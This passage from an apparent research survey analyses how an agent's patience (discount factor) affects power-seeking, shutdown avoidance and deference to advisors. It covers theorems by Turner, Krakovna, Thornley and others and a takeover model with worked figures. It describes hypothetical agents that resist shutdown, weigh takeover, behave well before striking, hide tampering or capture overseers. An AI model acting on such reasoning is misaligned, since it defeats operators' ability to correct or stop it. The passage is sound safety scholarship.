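In the paper's best-known claim, Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to one. They also caution that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, because agents in real tasks often cannot observe the full state and learned policies are rarely optimal.

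No level of patience rules out accepting shutdown, either. Turner and colleagues show, as Pitis does, that changing the rewards can make up for a change of γ and leave the same policies optimal. So if some goal makes an agent with γ = 0.5 shut down, another goal makes an agent with γ = 0.9999 do the same. The theorems also count reward functions and don't measure how much an agent would give up to stay on.

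### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that are compatible with an agent's training, because developers do not pick reward functions at random. They assume that training gives the agent a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's trained behaviour was optimal for that goal in every state the agent visited.

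Many goals can pass this test. Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit its behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it must choose between shutting down and carrying on. From there it can reach only states it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of those states does not affect how well a goal fits the training, so the swapping argument still works.

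Gamma affects the number of possible swaps. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. A state counts towards the total if the agent can make its discounted number of visits there exceed one. If n states count, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

In the hub example, the discounted number of visits to a room is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds one when γ is above 1/2. All nine rooms then count, so the guaranteed share is 9/10. Rooms behind the 100-state corridor count only when γ is above about 0.967. If five rooms adjoin the hub and four lie behind the corridor, the guaranteed share is 5/6 at γ = 0.9 and 9/10 at γ = 0.99.

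The guarantee covers the worst case. Under the earlier assumption of uniform rewards, with the rooms next to the hub and γ at 0.9, fewer than one reward function in 300 million would favour a shutdown that gives a reward only once. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier model in which every reward is negative except in a permanent "death" state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent with those rewards shuts down as soon as it can.

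Two of the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list are especially demanding. The first is that training picks among the compatible goals at random, with equal probability. The second is that the agent can reach no familiar state from the new situation, so its training has fixed none of the rewards involved. The second assumption would fail if developers had trained the agent to accept that very shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also cite Turner's 2022 caution that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward at all.

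### More options, or more left to chance

Two philosophers have asked whether the tendency also appears outside this framework. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers an agent whose basic desires are random and finds that it is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and making choices that give it more choices later. Gallow concludes that these biases provide at best weak support for the claim that superintelligent machines are likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

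The first and third biases can conflict, because an action that opens up many later choices also tends to make the outcome less predictable. In an online reply to a reader, Gallow reported having "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The hub example has no such conflict because the agent always gets the room it chooses. If the agent landed in a random room instead, having nine rooms would give the hub no advantage, and with uniform rewards only half of the reward functions would favour the hub at any γ.

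Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney drops discounting and gives the agent preferences over final outcomes in a finite tree of choices and chance events. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. An agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually produce the result of its own shutdown by doing nothing.

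But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict them all. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Without knowing which kind of goal is more common, no one can say which option has more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

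Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power is useful for almost every goal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and takes many resources, it may predict little. Similarly, the argument that agents avoid shutdown is strongest where resisting takes few resources and staying on keeps the agent's options open.

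### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that the theorems do not support warnings of an existential catastrophe. Such warnings need what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticised the same theorems, and Tarsney's paper is partly a response to such criticism.

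Thorstad's first complaint is premise shifting, meaning that the theorems address the wrong claim. They concern whether an agent avoids shutdown, but an agent might do that without wanting to disempower people. As Turner and colleagues use the term, even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. The conjecture about resources would help fill this gap, but it is unproven. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity might close off some of the agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

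A defender can concede most of this. Tarsney finds it plausible that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, some of the power one agent gains is power another loses. But Tarsney leaves the conditions to future work and does not claim to have established the wider argument for catastrophe.

The objection matters less if the question is whether shutdown works as a safe fallback, because avoiding shutdown is then itself the problem, whatever the agent's other goals are. Gunter and colleagues give a practical reason to focus on shutdown avoidance. If an agent seeks power in other ways but does not resist shutdown, people can switch it off once they notice, which probably limits the damage.

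Thorstad also argues that if the theorems did identify a threat, it would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent could move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the hub example, replacing the shutdown state with 91 dream states in which the agent could stay would reduce the share of reward functions that favour the rooms, in the limit, from 90% to 9%.

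Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for the view's defenders. If they accept the result, engineers have a simple fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

A defender of this view can accept the result and still doubt the fix. Gunter and colleagues study whether agents that do not resist shutdown in one environment would resist it in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than N + 1, as long as the policy does not "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state and break the guarantee. Dreamland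 would therefore need to have no exit at all, including any its designers had missed. An agent that preferred Dreamland to everything else would also do no useful work. Gunter and colleagues point out the same drawback in agents that seek their own shutdown.

The other side of the dilemma is to count only outcomes that the agent values differently. If all 91 dream states have the same reward, they count as one option, and the share that avoids them returns to nine in ten. But by the same rule, if the agent does not care which room it is in, the rooms also count as one option, and the share falls to half. Thorstad's objection succeeds on this point, because the nine-in-ten figure depends on which differences matter to the agent, and the map of states does not contain that information.

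**Motivational inertness.** An agent acts on its own values, even if a rearranged version of them would favour something else. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad gives the analogy of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but the person was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making the person much more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad expects that an imperfectly trained superintelligent agent could still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering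 humanity.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they add that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to compatible goals answers part of the objection, but they still assume that the goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones, which Thorstad disputes. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random either, but does point out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

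One way to combine the two positions is to treat the count as starting odds and ask how far training has to shift them. With nine rooms, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown. If training makes each goal that accepts shutdown nine times as likely as each goal that avoids it, the odds become even. Reducing the chance of avoidance to 1% requires a factor of 891. With 999 rooms, reaching 1% requires a factor of almost 99,000.

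Thorstad would deny that the difficulty grows with the number of rooms in this way. Whether it does depends on what the agent learns in training. If it learns a general rule to accept shutdown, it will follow that rule however many rooms there are. If it learns a separate value for each outcome, every extra room is another chance of finding something it prefers to being switched off.

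## How much a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

The theorems about reward functions count the goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but do not measure how much reward an agent would give up to avoid it. In the simplest case, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and learns that its operators will switch it off for good before the next step. By the earlier bribe calculation, preventing this is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent would give up as much as 9 units of reward at γ = 0.9 and 999 at γ = 0.999.

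*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows that patience has a similar effect on a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise a discounted sum. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a risk at every step.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press.

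Under the six conditions of the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will reliably try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Most of the conditions are mild. The agent thinks at least one step ahead. Its preferences are transitive, and its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. It prefers better chances of an outcome it likes more, and it does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it considers equally good. The sixth condition, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, is the most contested. Under this condition, the agent does not mind having tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.

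An agent would escape this theorem if it did not care whether anyone pressed the button. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can be indifferent in this way. It assumes Completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. If lives contain between zero and five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long life, and at most 6 of them can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

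Tampering usually costs time and resources, which the First Theorem ignores. The Third Theorem deals with these costs. It represents the agent's success at each step by a number and assumes that two lives are equally good if they have the same numbers and end in shutdown at the same step. It also assumes some patience:

- The agent will give up e units at an early step to gain ke units at a later one.
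- The agent will refuse e extra units at the early step if they cost it le units at the later one.

Now compare a life in which the agent keeps running with one that is identical until the later step, when the agent shuts down. Suppose the agent likes running at least as much as shutting down. It likes giving up e units early and then running with ke extra even more than running as before, so it must also prefer that trade to shutting down. If it instead prefers shutdown, the same reasoning shows that it would turn down e extra units early to shut down later. Either way, it will accept an early loss to influence a later press. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, so the same later gain or loss justifies a larger early sacrifice.

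With a constant discount factor, k and l only need to exceed 1/γᵈ, where d is the number of steps between the early loss and the later gain. Suppose staying on would bring a gain of 1,000 units in 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up less than 0.03 units now for that gain, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up about 366.

Thornley's example requires very little patience from the agent. A fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it does, it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 at the second. A discounting agent will do this if γ exceeds 50/101, just under a half.

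The theorem does not put a price on survival alone, because the later gain is part of the bargain. Nor does it establish whether a given agent would want to prevent the press or cause it. But it does show why impatience is an awkward remedy. Thornley considers training agents with a time-discounted reward and finds the idea promising, but any patience that makes an agent more useful also raises what it would pay to influence the button. The approach works only if people can keep the actual cost of tampering above that price. (Thornley's preferred remedy is to give up Completeness, so that agents have no preference between lives of different lengths.)

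### The price in Saklakov's model

In Saklakov's model, the agent earns 1 per step while it runs. As long as people control it, they shut it down with probability p at each step, and it earns nothing after that. The agent can instead take over, which always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. When it does, it loses a one-time amount C and the reward for that step. Since the agent faces the same choice at every step, its best policy is to take over immediately or never.

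If it never takes over, the hazard lowers its combined discount factor to γ(1 − p), so its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes over at once, its total is γ/(1 − γ) − C. Takeover therefore pays when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown per step. The table shows the most reward the agent could give up and still benefit from takeover at other values of γ and p.

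| γ | Hazard 0.01% per step | Hazard 1% per step | Hazard 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never pays | never pays | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | never pays | 48.75 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 89.8 | 908 | 989 |
| 0.9999 | 4,999 | 9,900 | 9,989 |

As γ approaches one, the value of staying under control levels off at 1/p steps' reward, where p is the chance of shutdown at each step. If p is 1%, that is 100 steps' reward. The value of a successful takeover keeps growing with the effective horizon, so the amount of reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown grows without limit.

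Takeover can be a bad idea even if C is zero, because the agent loses one step's reward. Setting C to zero and clearing the fractions gives (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0, whose root below one is

γ = (1 − √p)/(1 − p).

If the hazard p of shutdown is 1% per step, the agent takes over only when its discount factor γ is above about 0.91. This threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p, or 11 steps, although the agent could expect to run for about 100 steps before anyone shut it down. An agent with γ below 1/2 never takes over in this model, however high the hazard.

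Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If takeover benefits the agent and people know it, they should shut the agent down first, so peace is not stable. Distrust can also give an agent a reason to take over that it didn't have before. In the table, an agent with γ = 0.99 would not take over when the shutdown hazard is 0.01%, even if it had to give up nothing to do so, but it would give up almost 90 units of reward to take over if nervous operators raised the hazard to 10%.

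The formula is correct for the model, but Saklakov overstates how widely it applies. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, "most" reward functions can mean as few as half of them, and in the example of the hub and nine rooms, one in ten favours shutdown even in the limit. Saklakov nevertheless cites the theorems as proof that "almost all" reward functions favour preventing shutdown, with exceptions so rare that their probability is zero. The formula does not depend on this claim, because it sets the reward at 1 for running and 0 for shutdown. But an agent with other rewards may have no reason to take over.

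The model also makes takeover the only way to avoid the hazard. Thorstad, in the critique of power-seeking theorems discussed earlier, notes that shutdown avoidance would support a prediction of catastrophe if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary for it. Saklakov's "takeover" covers everything from disabling an off switch to using force, so the inequality does not show how far an agent would go.

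### When takeover can fail and shutdown has some value

The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions, that takeover always succeeds and that shutdown is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose instead that takeover succeeds with probability σ and that a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing from then on. Suppose also that if the agent stays under control and people shut it down, it values that outcome at u per step, where u is between 0 and 1.

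Taking over is now worth

σγ/(1 − γ) − C,

and staying under control is worth

u/(1 − γ) + (1 − u)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term of the second expression counts u at every step, and the second term adds 1 − u for each step the agent is still running.

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives their normalised values. With a fixed hazard p, the value of taking over tends to σ as γ approaches one, and the value of staying tends to u. The cost C drops out, however large it is, and so does the hazard. A sufficiently patient agent stays put if u exceeds σ and takes over if σ exceeds u. (In an exact tie, the finite terms favour staying.)

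The next table shows the lowest chance of success at which takeover pays, for a hazard of 1% per step.

| γ | No cost, u = 0 | Cost 1,000, u = 0 | No cost, u = 0.5 | No cost, u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51% | never pays | 76% | 96% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | never pays | 55% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 11% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.99999 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 50.05% | 90.01% |

If the agent places no value on shutdown, the more patient it is, the lower the chance of success it will accept when attempting a takeover. When an attempt sacrifices 1,000 steps' reward, the two less patient agents would never attempt one, but the most patient agent still would with a 1.1% chance of success. If the agent values shutdown half as much as running, the required chance stays above 50% at every level of patience.

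A one-off loss from taking over changes only the bias of the takeover policy, whereas the value of shutdown changes the gain of staying under control, and a patient agent prioritizes gain. Even if people shut the agent down immediately, compliance is worth roughly u/(1 − γ), while takeover is worth less than σ/(1 − γ). If u is at least σ, the agent therefore stays under control whatever the discount factor, the hazard or the one-off loss, so the designer doesn't need to know them.

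A penalty that recurs at every step also reduces the gain from takeover. Saklakov represents an aligned agent by either an enormous one-off penalty or a very negative reward at every step after takeover, and treats the two as equivalent, but they differ when the penalties are finite. With a 1% hazard and certain success, a one-off penalty of 1,000 deters an agent with γ = 0.999 but not one with γ = 0.9999. A penalty of 1 per step after takeover cancels the reward for running, so the agent has no reason to take over at any γ.

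If u is above 1, the agent prefers shutdown to running and has a reason to bring it about instead of doing its work. The safe range for u is therefore between σ and 1, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. To be safe, an agent with a 99% chance of success has to value shutdown at more than 0.99, which is close to indifference. Thornley mentions a 2015 proposal by Armstrong to make agents exactly indifferent by adding a correcting term to their objective, but Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents are still unsafe to shut down. The agent also acts on its own estimate of σ, so an overconfident agent may attempt a takeover that is bound to fail.

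It also matters whether the agent values shutdown after a failed takeover as much as shutdown it accepts. If it gets u per step in both cases, the normalised value of attempting a takeover tends to σ + (1 − σ)u. This is higher than u whenever σ is above zero and u is below one, so a sufficiently patient agent would make the attempt however small its chance of success. It can be deterred only if it gets u for accepting shutdown but not after a failed takeover.

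The limit also holds only if the hazard stays fixed as γ rises. An agent with γ = 0.9999 has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. If its hazard is one in a million per step, its risk of shutdown within that horizon is only about 1%. Even if it assigns shutdown a value of zero and takeover has no other downside, it needs a 99% chance of success before takeover is worth attempting.

Waiting can be worthwhile if the agent's chances improve with time, as Saklakov acknowledges they might. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9999 faces a 1% hazard per step, places no value on shutdown, and has a 50% chance of taking over successfully now but a 90% chance in ten steps. It has a 90% chance of surviving that long, so waiting raises its overall chance of success to about 81%, and a patient agent would behave well for ten steps and then try to take over.

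### Preferences that depend on a request

In both Thornley's setting and Saklakov's, the agent acts before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the request makes a large difference. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. According to Thorstad, the First Theorem describes only unconditional preferences, such as the dog's preference for eating, and these do not determine what an agent would do after a request.

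Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a person may ask for shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. One effect is that the agent can learn from the request. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an agent that is unsure of its true objective and treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about that objective. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its work is harmful, worth −100 per step, and that otherwise its work is worth 1 per step. It expects people to request shutdown in 90% of the harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones. After a request, the probability of harm rises to about 8%, and the expected value of continuing falls from 0.9 per step to about −7.3. The agent now prefers shutdown, which it values at zero. A more patient agent has a stronger preference for shutdown because it gives more weight to the losses that would follow from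 continuing.

An agent that respects people's wishes might not mind interfering with a button that nobody has mentioned, but would mind preventing a press after a request. This also violates the condition about tampering, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem no longer applies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its model. Each outcome in that model includes whether the agent shuts down, and blocking must always be an inferior choice when the instruction is to shut down.

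Thorstad also drops Thornley's rule against causing the shutdown button to be pressed, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability, which Gunter and colleagues discuss, goes further by requiring the agent to ensure that people issue the shutdown command whenever continuing has negative expected utility.

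Thornley's side has several possible answers. One is that the agent may not have the doubts that make a request informative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. If the agent in the example starts with a one-in-a-million chance of harm instead of one in a thousand, carrying on is still worth about 0.99 per step after the request, so the agent has no reason to comply. More generally, Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that oversight is purely a burden only to an agent that expects no benefit from correction. An agent that is certain of its goal can still welcome oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes in carrying the goal out.

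The agent might also prevent the shutdown request from being made. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, describes the aim as an AI that follows one goal while the button is unpressed and a different one after a press. A press may set back the first goal, so an agent following that goal has a reason to prevent it. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires agents not to prevent requests. A preference for obeying requests does not ensure this, but doubt about the objective can. In the example with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, letting people make requests and complying with them is worth about 0.98 per step, compared with 0.90 if the agent blocks them in advance.

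Concern for people also doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect their requests. Clark points out that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still influence the few people who can override it. If the agent adds up welfare over a whole population, it may count capturing a handful of overseers as only a small loss. According to Clark, this loophole closes if the agent treats autonomy as a constraint it may not violate, or if being governed without accountability counts as a loss for everyone.

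Thornley doubts that training can give an agent a reliable aversion to tampering. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, but it might instead hide its behaviour, mislead the people in charge, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. It might learn to avoid only the methods its developers trained against. The aversion might also be too weak, so that an unusually good opportunity outweighs it, and the Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will sometimes give up a lot to pursue such opportunities.

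Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley's argument that full alignment is hard does not show that the agent has this disposition, because an agent may often fail to do what people want and still heed an emphatic warning of disaster.

This reply is strongest for the catastrophic cases that Thorstad's paper is about, but most shutdowns would be more routine. If operators switch an agent off to save electricity or install a newer version, and the agent knows this, the request is no evidence that its work is harmful. The agent then has to comply out of respect for the request itself. The calculation with σ and u shows that a patient enough agent will still disobey if it treats disobedience as a one-time loss. Patience does not weaken the motive to comply if the agent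 keeps valuing the fact that it complied, or keeps losing value because it did not.

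## The view that patience makes deferring to a trusted advisor worthwhile

A patient agent that does not yet know which actions lead into traps can protect its future rewards by asking for advice for a few steps. Several researchers have designed learning agents around this idea and proved how well those agents perform.

### The trap problem

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two small environments. In both, the agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step and can take action A or B. In the first environment, A keeps the agent in that state, and B sends it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped.

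The agent must act before it has any evidence of which environment it is in. If it chooses A with probability q, its expected loss of normalised value is (1 − q)γ in the first environment and qγ in the second. Whatever q is, one of these losses is at least γ/2, which is 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and almost 0.5 at γ = 0.999. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking an action that may be fatal.

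Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to low reward forever, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

An advisor who knows the environment can solve the problem with one answer. Suppose that getting the answer takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. At γ = 0.999, the agent loses 1% of the normalised value through the delay, compared with 50% on average if it guesses. At γ = 0.9, it loses 65% through the delay and 45% on average if it guesses, so the impatient agent does better by guessing.

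Most theoretical work on learning avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, as Boone and Tuynman do, or that the agent periodically restarts. Another approach is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in a trap performs perfectly by that standard, since no other policy would earn more from there.

### Exploration without help

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that even the forgiving standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best value available from its current position.

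Suppose such an agent has tried some course of action 50 times without success. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. An agent that never makes the 51st try would fail in that environment, so an agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to make it. The same argument applies to the 52nd try and every try after it. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 tries is 37%, and of surviving 1,000 about 0.004%.

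Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses access to any repeated opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. The conclusion holds for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

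Patience does not prevent this, since the theorem covers any discounting scheme whose weights have a finite sum. Patience can even increase exploration in agents that are not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the rewards never start. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the rewards will ever start falls below 1%, and no further try is worth the reward it gives up.

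With γ = 0.999, however, the same agent would do better to try once more at step 200, because trying is worth about 0.502 and giving up is worth 0.5. In this example, the agent loses only one step's reward if the try fails. But a patient agent also has more reason to test actions whose failure might be permanent, because it values the rewards of a success further into the future. To benefit from its patience, it needs a way to find out which experiments are safe.

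### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's design, that information comes from an advisor. The agent knows the reward of each state but not how its actions change the state. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At every step the agent either acts or hands over to the advisor. After a handover it sees what the advisor did and what happened.

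The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs. It plans to follow a policy that would be optimal in the long run if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each step, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. An action is safe under a hypothesis if the advisor described by that hypothesis would sometimes take it.
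3. If the action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it hands over.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it sampled, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and hands over when there are none.

In the two-environment example, suppose the agent samples the first hypothesis and plans to take A. Under the second hypothesis the advisor would never take A, so the agent defers. The advisor takes A, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent takes A by itself from then on.

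The advisor must meet two conditions in every state. First, it never enters a trap, so none of its actions lowers the best long-run average reward still available. Second, it takes a Blackwell optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor. For example, an advisor that leaves the water pump idle 90% of the time and otherwise runs it gently meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1. It earns only 0.1 per step on average, as would an agent that always deferred to it, but an agent can learn to earn almost 1 by watching it.

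The handovers eventually stop because each one is informative. The agent hands over only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is evidence about which is true. Kosoy shows that the expected information from each handover is at least roughly proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of handovers is at most roughly proportional to ln N/(ηε).

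Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise it would keep asking the advisor for as long as any far-fetched hypothesis made its planned action look dangerous. But there is a small chance, at most about ηN, that the agent discards the true hypothesis, and it may then enter a trap.

### How much advice a patient agent needs

A more patient agent uses a lower threshold η and longer intervals. Kosoy proves that, with suitable choices of both, the normalised regret compared with the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of handovers grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The table shows these rates without their constants.

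| 1 − γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Normalised regret | Handovers | Handovers as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001% |

When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent makes ten times as many requests to the advisor and loses a tenth as large a share of the available reward. If each handover also required 100 steps of waiting, the waiting would take up 10% of the shorter horizon but only 0.01% of the longer one.

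The constants are large. The regret in the table has to be multiplied by an unspecified universal constant and by

(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (t + 1))^(1/4),

where t reflects how much a recoverable mistake can cost. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, this factor is about 5.7 for two hypotheses and about 3,200 for 100. Since normalised regret can never exceed 1, a bound above 1 is worthless. Even if the universal constant is 1, the bound for 100 hypotheses becomes informative only when the effective horizon exceeds about 10¹⁴ steps, or more than three million years at one step per second. The discount factor must also lie above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis on the list, which can itself require an enormous horizon.

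Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. A normalised regret of 0.1 could mean the agent loses a little reward all the time, or that it has a 10% chance of losing everything. Kosoy's bound allows for both, because it includes the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis. That risk falls as γ rises, but only because the designer gives a more patient agent a lower threshold η.

### Learning when no situation repeats

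Kosoy's bound covers finitely many states and hypotheses, but a robot or a surgical system will hardly ever meet the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues prove a result for infinitely many states, describing each state by n numbers and assuming that advice carries over between similar states. If the mentor (their word for the advisor) took an action in one state, the loss from copying it in another is at most a constant times the distance between the two states. They give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks.

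Their agent predicts what the mentor would do and then looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks again and follows the answer. Otherwise it follows its own prediction. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues' model has no discount factor. The agent runs for T steps, all weighted equally, and T serves as the effective horizon, so they let T grow where Kosoy lets γ approach one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink as T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

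If one number describes the state, the regret per step shrinks as T^(−1/4), which matches Kosoy's rate with T in place of 1/(1 − γ). But the agent asks far more often. At T = 100 million, the formula gives a million requests, compared with 100 from Kosoy's. If ten numbers describe the state, the agent still asks on about 43% of the 100 million steps, and the share falls to 10% only at T = 10²². Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak when many numbers describe the state, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve them.

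An agent that runs for longer must be more careful at every step, because a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore make the agent stricter about which states count as similar when T is larger. With this adjustment, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero as T grows. They then prove that any agent with this property for every way of defining catastrophe also nearly matches the mentor's total reward.

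Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare their agent with the mentor. Their agent never observes its rewards, so it cannot discover that the mentor is doing badly. It must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem.

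### Caution set separately from patience

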